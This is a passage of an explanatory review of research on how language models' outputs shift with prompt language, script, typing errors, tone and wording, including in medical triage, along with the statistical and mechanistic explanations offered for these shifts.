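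All five models had near-perfect scores on the Korean and English prompts when the prompt stated the reply language, so they can write English well enough. Their difficulty is working out which language the user expects, and they seem to rely on superficial cues. They were more likely to reply in Korean when more of the prompt's characters were Korean and when its last word was Korean. Whether the first word was Korean made no difference. These are correlations across different questions. Moving the Korean noun within a single question would test whether its position alone can change the reply language.

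Oh and colleagues also tested prompts with an instruction in one language and a text in another. A user who asks in Korean whether an English passage was written by AI should get an answer in Korean, but a user who asks in Korean for the passage to be edited should get the result in English. The five models chose the correct language only 58 to 68 per cent of the time.

Telling the models to decide on a language before answering often made matters worse. On average, over 92 per cent of replies were in the language the model had chosen, so when a reply was in the wrong language, the model had usually chosen the wrong one. A written rule to use the matrix language raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on English questions with Korean nouns from 22 to 97 per cent. The same rule raised GPT-5.1's score only from 24 to 41 per cent and lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75 to 26 per cent.

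Training OLMo on about 1,000 pairs of right- and wrong-language replies raised its score on these questions by eight or nine points. It also raised the score on English questions with Chinese nouns, which were not in the training data, by about 16 points. On prompts with an instruction in one language and a text in the other, the score rose by six points when the instruction was in Korean but fell by four when the instruction was in English.

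### Side effects of training

Oh and colleagues suggest that the bias against English comes from training examples in which mixed-language prompts mostly had non-English replies, but they didn't test this by examining the training data. They compared base models with tuned ones and found that tuning on human preferences made English replies rarer when English was expected. Later training on problems with checkable answers partly reversed this change.

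Preference training also seems to increase stray characters from unrelated languages. When OLMo answered Korean questions containing English nouns, these characters appeared in 0.2 per cent of the base model's replies and 7.8 per cent of replies after preference training. Most were Russian, and one Korean reply contained the Russian word for "colonialism" with a Korean syllable in the middle. Command R's word-level rate also fell after preference training, so the effect is not limited to OLMo, but neither experiment shows what causes it.

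Researchers traced one case of wrong-language replies to a specific fault in the data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a second model to describe Claude's internal activity in words. In five conversations, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and presented the user as a non-native English speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

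Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* attributes replies in the wrong language to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers suspected that such pairs existed before they found them, which strongly supports this explanation. Only retraining without them would show how much of the behaviour the pairs account for.

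### Switching inside a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and it may write those steps in English even when it answers an Arabic question in Arabic. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, therefore measured the language of the steps and the language of the answer separately. They gave eight open models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages, and instructed them to think and answer in the language of the problem.

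Qwen3-30B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when asked to. Yet even on the hardest problems, it gave at least 90 per cent of its answers in the requested language for each of the eight languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed the language of both its reasoning and its answers as the problems got harder.

| Language and level | Reasoning in the requested language | Answer in the requested language | Correct |
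|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, easiest | 97.9 | 98.1 | 47.5 |
| Bengali, second | 1.6 | 0.5 | 50.9 |
| Swahili, easiest | 89.9 | 85.3 | 4.5 |
| Swahili, second | 1.9 | 1.6 | 35.7 |

The model solved more of the harder problems, probably because it had stopped using a language in which it reasons badly. A test that marked only the mathematics would show an improvement, although hardly any of the answers were in Bengali or Swahili. Letting the model reason in any language did not stop it from answering in the wrong one. For six of the eight languages, fewer than 90 per cent of its answers at the hardest level were in the requested language.

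Mixing languages within the reasoning may be useful. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built and later extended CORE, a collection of reasoning texts. Their largest analysis covers 80,532 responses to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The responses came from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Each question was in a single language, so any mixing came from the model.

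They distinguish how evenly a text divides between languages from how often it switches. If $p_j$ is the share of tokens in language $j$, $N$ the number of languages, $n$ the number of tokens and $S$ the number of places where the language changes from one token to the next, then

$$\text{evenness}=\frac{1-\sum_j p_j^2}{(N-1)\sum_j p_j^2},\qquad \text{density}=\frac{S}{n-1}.$$

A text with 50 Hindi tokens followed by 50 English ones has an evenness of 1 and a density of 0.01. If the languages alternate at every token, both measures are 1.

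Answers were more often correct when the languages were mixed more evenly and when the words from the other language had the right meaning, and less often correct when switching was dense. Lin and Jurgens controlled for differences between models, languages and questions, but these are still correlations. Frequent switching might be a result of a model's errors rather than their cause. The result for density is also less certain, because an earlier analysis of about 7,000 responses found no significant association.

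Their training experiments come closer to showing a cause. Practice in translating ordinary sentences into English made the models' switches more accurate and raised the share of correct answers by 2.3 percentage points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. But the practice may also have helped the models understand the questions, which would raise the score even if better switching did not.

Preventing the switches is a more direct test. Mazumder and Anil cite a 2025 experiment in which forcing a bilingual model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 5.6 points. It would therefore have been a mistake to stop that model from mixing languages in its reasoning, even if such a rule might be sensible for its replies.

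## Patient messages in a different style or script

A patient can't tell when a typing error or an exclamation mark has changed a model's medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' messages in ways that should not affect the advice and measured how often it changed. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied a variation common in India, where people type messages either in their own script or in Latin letters.

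### Nine edits to a patient's message

Gourabathina and colleagues used 61 cases from OncQA, which pairs invented records of cancer patients with a question from each patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. Llama-3-8B made four of the edits: it swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the message sound unsure, or added "colourful" language such as exclamations. A simple program made the other five:

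- exclamation marks in place of full stops
- all capitals
- all lower case
- wrong or extra letters at 3 per cent of positions
- extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5 per cent of positions.

In one case, a melanoma patient has developed a rash and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. The colourful version starts with "Oh god" and asks whether it is "really" a side effect. The uncertain version adds "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe".

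GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a test, a referral or another medical resource.

Let $T_i$ be the decision for original message $i$, $T'_i$ the decision for the edited version and $V_i$ the clinicians' own decision. Each is $+$ if it gives the patient more care and $-$ if it gives less, so advice to manage at home counts as $-$. The rate of any change is the flip rate for a single edit. With $n$ cases, of which $m$ have a clinicians' decision, the other two rates are

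$$\text{less care}=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1[T_i=+,\,T'_i=-],$$

$$\text{wrongly less care}=\frac1m\sum_i\mathbf 1[T_i=+,\,T'_i=-,\,V_i=+].$$

A model's advice can also change between runs on the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted how often it changed when they reran the original. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the decision on managing at home.

| Edit | Any change | Switch to managing at home | Wrong switch to managing at home |
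|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The changes in the first column average 7.7 points, in line with the 7 to 9 per cent that Gourabathina and colleagues give in their summary. Those for the other two decisions average a little over 2 points.

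The 7 to 9 per cent figure counts changes in both directions, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* presents it as an increase in advice to manage at home. Switches to managing at home rose by 3.8 points on average, about half of the total.

Wrong switches to managing at home rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points. That is roughly five cases per run, since clinicians' decisions were available for only about 140 of the cases. Overall accuracy did not change, so gains elsewhere must have offset these errors. The errors still matter because wrongly keeping a patient at home is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment.

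Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero and report that 24 per cent of recommendations changed. But their table gives 24 per cent for the unedited messages too, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven of the edits (all but the two changes of tone) lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average when the models read a case description, and by 7.6 when they questioned a simulated patient. These two drops are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse.

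### The gap between women and men

When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men. With most of the edits, the models changed their advice on seeing a clinician more often for women, and more often wrongly stopped recommending that women see one. They changed their advice on managing at home more often for men, but the mistaken changes to less care still affected more women.

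The women and men in these datasets have different illnesses, so the gap may not be a response to gender. A cleaner test would compare each message with its gender-swapped copy and count how often the woman's version led to less care.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. Even the best model guessed right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A model's impression of the patient may influence its advice, but the medical details could also influence both the guess and the advice. For instance, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the OncQA patients it took for women, perhaps because it tended to guess that the more urgent cases were men.

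### Do clinicians change their decisions too?

If doctors also respond to tone, a model that does so may only be treating the message as a doctor would. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked models and 36 American medical students to make the same three decisions. The texts included 100 patient messages, each rewritten in versions that swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the tone uncertain or colourful.

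They measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the decision on the original message, $a$, is a good predictor of the decision on the edited one, $b$:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

The students scored significantly higher than the models for nearly all edits and decisions, and Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to gender and tone. But the measure gives a low score to anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. With natural logarithms, a student who recommends managing at home in half of the cases and changes a fifth of their decisions after an edit scores 0.19. A model that recommends managing at home in two cases out of 100 and never changes a decision scores only 0.10. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores do not show that they changed their advice.

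Other figures from the same experiment suggest that colourful language changed the students' decisions. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about managing at home in 38 per cent of cases on the original OncQA messages and 94 per cent on the colourful versions. As the models had rarely recommended managing at home to begin with, most of the increase must come from students who stopped recommending it.

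The students may have had good reason to, because some rewrites changed what the message said as well as its style. In one original message, a patient who almost passed out asks what would help. The colourful version also asks whether to head to the emergency room, "pronto". The uncertain version suggests low blood pressure as a cause and casts doubt on whether the patient nearly fainted at all. Colourful rewrites lengthened OncQA messages by 47 per cent in this experiment, compared with about 15 per cent in *The Medium is the Message*, so the rewrites in that earlier paper probably added less content.

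*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with ten qualified doctors, handles this problem better. Three doctors judged each case, and the researchers took the majority decision on the original message as correct. They kept only the cases in which the majority decision was the same for the edited message. The table shows how much accuracy changed on these cases, averaged over the two gender changes and the two tone changes.

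| Reader | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The doctors' own figure is not very informative, because selecting cases where their majority decision did not change almost guarantees a result near zero. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative. The edit gave most doctors no reason to decide differently in these cases, yet Qwen and DeepSeek became much less accurate. MedGemma's accuracy hardly changed, but it was the lowest of the five on the original messages.

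Over all cases, colourful language cost GPT-4o 10.1 points. Some of that loss may come from rewrites that changed the doctors' decisions too.

In this experiment the models tended to recommend too much care, and the edits often strengthened that tendency. *The Medium is the Message* found the opposite error, too little care. This may be because the earlier experiment extracted decisions from long replies, which may mention home care alongside other advice. The evidence that edits change a model's advice is stronger than the evidence that they make it recommend less care.

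Spelling mistakes do not harm every medical task. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) added typing errors to text, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words. The tasks were to identify the emotion in a tweet, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about medical notes. In 151 of 270 comparisons, the score improved or fell by less than 5 per cent of its original value. Deleting words lowered scores the most, as one would expect because it removes information. These are average scores, though, and individual answers may have changed more.

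### Asking whether a treatment works or doesn't

Patients also phrase questions according to what they hope or fear. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,614 pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y an illness. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the two replies drew the same conclusion.

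A model's conclusions agreed 76.2 per cent of the time when it answered the positive question twice, and 72.0 per cent of the time when it answered one positive and one negative question. Framing therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points, much less than the 24 per cent disagreement between two replies to the same question.

Yun and colleagues did not run the negative question twice. If negative questions produce more varied replies, agreement would fall even if the framing did not push the model in either direction. Some pairs also contain two different requests. Correct answers to a request for studies showing that a treatment is good and a request for studies showing that it is harmful can support opposite conclusions.

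The gap grew from 3.0 points for single questions to 7.7 in conversations of four messages. By the last message, the user was thanking the model for recommending the treatment or for advising against it, whatever the model had said. These conversations therefore test whether a model gives in to pressure as well as whether it is sensitive to wording. Replacing medical terms with plain language, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", did not significantly change the framing effect.

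### Real messages in two scripts

Khullar and colleagues studied 3,153 real messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, drawn from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations supplied by a maternal health charity in India. They report that 83 per cent of the Hindi messages and 73 per cent of the Telugu messages were romanised, though their counts for Hindi (702 of 860) give 82 per cent.

Annotators sorted the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with insufficient information. Two annotators agreed on 87.5 per cent of a sample of 200. Eight models then did the same task at temperature zero, with a list of emergency symptoms in the prompt.

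The score is a weighted F1. For each label $k$, let $P_k$ be the share of the model's $k$ labels that are correct, $R_k$ the share of true $k$ messages that the model finds, and $n_k$ the number of such messages out of $n$. Then

$$F=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}.$$

The table gives this score out of 100 for two of the models. The gap is the score on messages in the language's own script minus the score on romanised ones.

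| Language | GPT-4o, own script | GPT-4o, romanised | Gap | Qwen3-80B, own script | Qwen3-80B, romanised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 3.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 11.5 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 8.2 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 8.4 | 77.6 | 66.6 | 11.0 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 8.9 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 11.8 |
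| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 2.8 | 81.8 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| All | 78.5 | 75.9 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |

Across all eight models, gaps in Nepali often exceeded 15 points and reached 24. In Punjabi, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 had only small gaps. Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages, still lost nearly 7 points overall.

The overall gaps are too small because the two sets of messages contain different mixes of languages. Hindi, on which the models do well, makes up 40 per cent of the romanised messages but 15 per cent of those in other scripts. Weighting each language's gap by its number of romanised messages gives an average gap of about 5 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Qwen3-80B.

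### Is the script to blame?

People who type in Latin letters may also write about different problems, or more carelessly. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues took 453 messages from HealthBench, a benchmark whose messages doctors had already rated for urgency. They used GPT-4o to translate each message into the six languages, once in the usual script and once in Latin letters. Although the content was identical, five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points.

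In the reverse test, GPT-4o converted the real romanised messages into their native script. This raised its own score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English helped slightly less.

Both tests suggest that the script itself matters, but GPT-4o prepared the text in each. It may have translated less accurately into Latin letters, and it probably corrected spelling when it converted real messages. Winata and colleagues found no consistent loss when they romanised mixed-language trivia questions, so the effect may depend on the task. Unfamiliar tokens are one possible cause, as with typing errors, but Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

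### What kind of errors the models made

The next table averages the four best models. It shows, in per cent, how they labelled true emergencies and non-emergencies.

| True label | Model's label | Own script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
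| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8 | 25.2 |

Romanisation mostly made the models more likely to label a message as having insufficient information. They gave this label to twice as many non-emergencies, but they recognised almost as many emergencies as before. They also made the most dangerous kind of mistake, dismissing an emergency as harmless, less often. However, the delay caused by asking for more information can also be harmful.

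Khullar and colleagues give this Hindi message as an example:

> 8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye

One Hindi message means "In the 8th month, what should or should not be done". GPT-4o correctly described it as a general inquiry, but labelled it as having insufficient information. It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as non-emergency. The Hindi writer also shortened several words, such as "krna" for "karna", so the two messages differ in more than script.

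To find out whether models misunderstood such messages or misjudged them, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and decide whether Qwen3-32B had grasped the main medical point. GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators 86 per cent of the time. Among the real romanised messages that Qwen labelled wrongly, it had understood 73 per cent of those in Hindi but only 19 per cent of those in Kannada.

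They then compared Qwen's scores on the HealthBench messages it had understood in both scripts. It scored 74.8 in the usual script, almost the same as in English, and 70.9 in Latin letters. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this penalty of 3.8 points (the scores are rounded).

In one case, a patient who had colon surgery three days earlier has stomach pain and a fever. Qwen correctly classified the message as an emergency when it was written in Hindi script. When it was written in Latin letters, Qwen's answer included the surgery, pain, fever and a possible infection, but classified the message as only "conditionally" an emergency. Qwen sampled its words at random, so a second run might have given a different result.

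The penalty varied widely between languages. It was 11.2 points in Kannada, 8.9 in Marathi and 4.7 in Nepali, but only 2.0 in Hindi and 1.0 in Telugu, and in Punjabi the romanised versions scored slightly higher. GPT-5.1 had instructions to accept a reading that missed minor details, so some of the penalty could come from details that Qwen lost in Latin letters but not in the usual script.

### A second pass for uncertain cases

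Khullar and colleagues tested a remedy that uses this hesitation to decide which messages need a second pass. The model labelled every message once, and they accepted its answer if it was "emergency" or "non-emergency". If the model answered that there was insufficient information, a second prompt had it rewrite the message in its usual script, reason step by step and then choose a label. The table compares this with using the second prompt for every message. Emergency recall is the percentage of true emergencies that the model labels as such.

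| Model and method | Score, own script | Score, romanised | Emergency recall, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first pass only | 78.5 | 75.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, second prompt for all | 77.7 | 77.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, second pass if uncertain | 81.3 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, first pass only | 78.2 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, second prompt for all | 80.3 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, second pass if uncertain | 80.7 | 76.4 | 71.5 |

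The selective second pass closed the gap for GPT-4o and reduced it from 7.7 to 4.3 points for Qwen3-80B. Keeping the first answer when the model is confident matters, because using the second prompt for every message made GPT-4o miss many more emergencies.

GPT-4o needed a second pass for 24 per cent of messages and Qwen3-80B for 16 per cent. Khullar and colleagues say that this cut output tokens by 76 and 85 per cent compared with using the second prompt for all messages. Their token counts show smaller reductions, from 329,000 to 249,000 for GPT-4o (24 per cent) and from 668,000 to 319,000 for Qwen3-80B (52 per cent).

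The improvement may have little to do with the script. Annotators judged that only 2.4 per cent of the messages actually lacked information, so most of those in the second pass already had a wrong label, and almost any second attempt would correct some of them. A second pass without the change of script would show how much the rewriting adds. The method also can't correct the label of an emergency that the model has confidently called a non-emergency. GPT-4o still failed to recognise three in ten romanised emergencies when the method was used.

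### The estimate of two million excess errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the difference between scripts could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity they worked with. Its programmes have reached 41 million people since 2014, 56 per cent of the messages in the sample were romanised, and the average penalty across models and languages was 8.6 per cent:

$$41{,}000{,}000\times0.56\times0.086\approx1{,}970{,}000.$$

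The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions:

- All 41 million people send one message each, and a model triages it. The charity's programmes reached these people over more than a decade, and many may never have written to it.
- The 56 per cent applies to all of them. Khullar and colleagues chose the sample to cover every language, so its mixture need not match the charity's.
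- A loss of 8.6 in the average score means 8.6 more wrong labels per 100 messages. The score is a weighted F1, which is not the same as the share of correct labels, and the average includes weak models that a health service would be unlikely to choose.
- The same people would get the lower error rate if they wrote in their own script.

The third assumption is reasonable. In a direct count of wrong labels, GPT-4o made errors on 25.7 per cent of messages in their own script and 32.4 per cent of romanised ones, a difference of 6.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 8.0 points. Using GPT-4o's 6.7-point difference lowers the estimate to about 1.5 million, and using the 5.4-point gap on identical content lowers it to about 1.2 million.

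The number of messages matters far more. For the 133,000 conversations the charity supplied, with one message each, the same calculation gives about 6,400 extra errors. Most would probably be unnecessary requests for more information, because romanisation increased that error most.

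## Why small changes move the output

A rewording can flip a model's answer while barely changing its probabilities. Suppose a model that sorts patient messages gives "emergency" a probability of 52 per cent and "non-emergency" 48 per cent. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, show how far the leading answer is ahead. Here they are for this near-tie and for a model that is 95 per cent sure:

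$$\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48}=0.08,\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.94.$$

When a model has two possible answers, greedy decoding picks the more probable one. An edit that lowers that answer's log-odds by 0.1 would reduce a probability of 52 per cent to 49.5, which changes the output, but would reduce 95 per cent only to 94.5, which does not. The smallest drop that changes the output is just over 0.08 at 52 per cent and almost 37 times as large at 95 per cent.

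### How many flips are near-ties

Many of the answers that change seem to be ones the model only narrowly preferred. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on French questions, after removing apostrophes or accents or adding typing errors. They sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four groups, by the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. In every model, flips to a wrong answer were most common in the group with the smallest gap. They scored the models by log-likelihood, so some of these flips might not appear in written replies.

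Two other experiments support this. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to the prompt when they were more confident. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, the model's uncertainty about a medical image predicted which answers would flip when the question was paraphrased. When an answer that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the model had been less certain of the flipped answer in 82 per cent of pairs. These are correlations, and a question that leaves a model unsure may also be harder in other ways.

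An edit can also push many answers in the same direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images and added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. If $m_0$ is the log-odds of "yes" without the passage and $m_c$ the log-odds with it, a straight line fits the results well:

$$m_c\approx a\,m_0+b.$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about which objects are in a picture, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. A "yes" therefore stays a "yes" only if $m_0$ is above $1.05/0.55=1.91$, which corresponds to a probability of 87 per cent. A "yes" at 80 per cent would drop to 43 per cent and flip, while one at 95 per cent would drop to 64 per cent and stay. Only 2.3 per cent of the answers flipped, so few of them can have been a "yes" with a probability between 50 and 87 per cent.

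Rewording a question can change the answer even when the model strongly favoured it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested Google's MedGemma-4B on chest X-rays in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), the model gave "yes" log-odds of 8.75, a probability of 99.98 per cent. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it gave "yes" log-odds of −0.625, or 35 per cent.

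This pair comes from a collection of cases where the answer flipped, so it isn't typical. On 158 ordinary questions, rewording shifted the log-odds by 1.63 on average, and 14.6 per cent of answers flipped. A shift of that size can overturn a lead of 83 to 17, so near-ties explain which answers are most vulnerable, but not why the shifts are so large.

Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the extreme case to one feature of the model's internal activity. Undoing the change in that feature raised the log-odds from −0.625 to 2.0, reversing 28 per cent of the shift. Doing the same with ten other features reversed 8 per cent on average. They think the feature distinguishes questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out. That distinction can't fully explain the feature's activity, because both pleural questions ask about presence, yet the feature was inactive for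 one and strongly active for the other.

### One changed word in a long reply

A single changed word matters more in a long reply, because every later token depends on it. Suppose a user asks whether to repair an old boiler, and the model is split 52 to 48 between starting with "Yes" and starting with "No". A tiny shift in these probabilities makes it start with "No". Reasons to replace the boiler are then more probable than reasons to keep it, and the reply may not share a single sentence with one that starts with "Yes".

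A long reply also has more places where this can happen. If a rewording had a 1 per cent chance of changing the choice at each token, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens would be

$$1-0.99^{200}=0.87.$$

Most such changes are harmless, like replacing "big" with "large". A change matters when it commits the reply to a conclusion, although a model that reasons before answering may still reverse that conclusion.

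### Liu and Chu's bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the size of the shifts themselves. Each layer of a model turns a token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token. They derive a limit on how far the prediction can move when the hidden state changes:

1. Let $f(h)$ be the log-probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option, when the hidden state is $h$. Two prompts with the same meaning produce the states $h_0$ and $h_1$, which differ by $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$.
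2. Over a short distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. The first-order Taylor expansion is
$$f(h_1)-f(h_0)=\nabla f(h_0)\cdot\Delta h+\text{remainder}.$$
The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how quickly the log-probability rises as each number in the hidden state increases.
3. The remainder shrinks with the square of the distance, so drop it if the two states are close.
4. The product $\nabla f\cdot\Delta h$ equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so
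$$|f(h_1)-f(h_0)|\lesssim\|\nabla f(h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|.$$

In an example where the hidden state has only two numbers, the gradient of the log-probability is $(0.3,\,0.4)$, which has length 0.5. A rewording that moves the state by $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, a distance of 1, gives a bound of 0.5. The log-probability changes by the full bound, $-0.18-0.32=-0.5$, which lowers a probability of 52 per cent to 32 per cent. A rewording that moves the state by $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ has the same distance and bound, but changes the log-probability by $0.24-0.24=0$.

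Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using the twelve templates of Zhuo and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose.

Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier. In its first three stages, images of the same class moved closer together, though they moved apart again in the fourth. They conclude that language models don't group prompts by meaning and have to learn each wording separately.

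Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits the evidence that misspellings break words into unfamiliar tokens. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing a word moves the state more than shifting token positions.

### What the bound can and can't explain

A high bound makes a large change possible, but the actual change may be small. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3000}\approx0.02$, so a random move would produce a change of only about 2 per cent of the bound. The moves caused by rewording are probably not random, but we cannot infer their direction from the bound alone.

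The approximation also assumes that the two states are close together, and a distance of 70 doesn't seem close. That figure isn't comparable with the ResNet results, either. Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's states to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2, and they can't have done the same for the language model. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same.

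The growth across layers matters less than it seems for another reason. If the approximation held at every layer, every layer's bound would apply to the same difference in output between two prompts. The smallest bound would therefore limit that difference, however large the others were.

Liu and Chu obtained better evidence by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's at one layer, which forced the distance at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer had differed by 2.49 on average between prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank in all eleven models.

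This confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording, which is close to true by construction, since copying the state in the last layer would make the two outputs identical. The remaining difference of 0.73 is also a problem for the bound, because under the formula there can be no change when the distance is zero. The difference probably remains because the later layers still use information from the other tokens of the prompt, where the two wordings differ.

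Liu and Chu also found that the template had more influence than the question on the correct letter's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, in nine of the eleven models. However, some templates end with "Answer:" and others with the text of the last option. After "Answer:", a letter is a likely next token whatever the question, so the scores of all four letters may rise together. That would make the template look influential even if no answer changed. Hua and colleagues found the same problem with log-likelihood scoring.

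These results cover only one token, in models with at most 4 billion parameters. The bound describes how a difference in wording could affect the output, but there is still no evidence that larger models behave the same way.

### Familiar wording

An older explanation, proposed by Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, is that models do better with wording similar to their training data. They had found large differences in accuracy between similar prompts. With OPT-175B, a large open model from Meta, the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" gave 41 per cent accuracy in sorting news articles, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" gave 71 per cent.

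Counting how often each prompt occurs in the training data didn't work, because only nine of the 108 prompts for this task appeared there word for word. Gonen and colleagues used perplexity instead, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower values mean more predictable text.

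On the news task, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, so prompts whose text the model predicted better tended to give higher accuracy. Most of the other tasks showed the same tendency, but for OPT-175B the correlation was −0.04 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and +0.14 for film reviews. Choosing prompts by low perplexity raised accuracy by about two points on average.

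In a more controlled test, *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) found that neither perplexity nor word frequency generally explained accuracy across five models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its 550 handwritten prompts varied one feature at a time, such as the tense, the mood or a single noun. On one dataset, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy in LLaMA-30B (a rank correlation of 0.46) but with lower accuracy in OPT-30B (−0.59).

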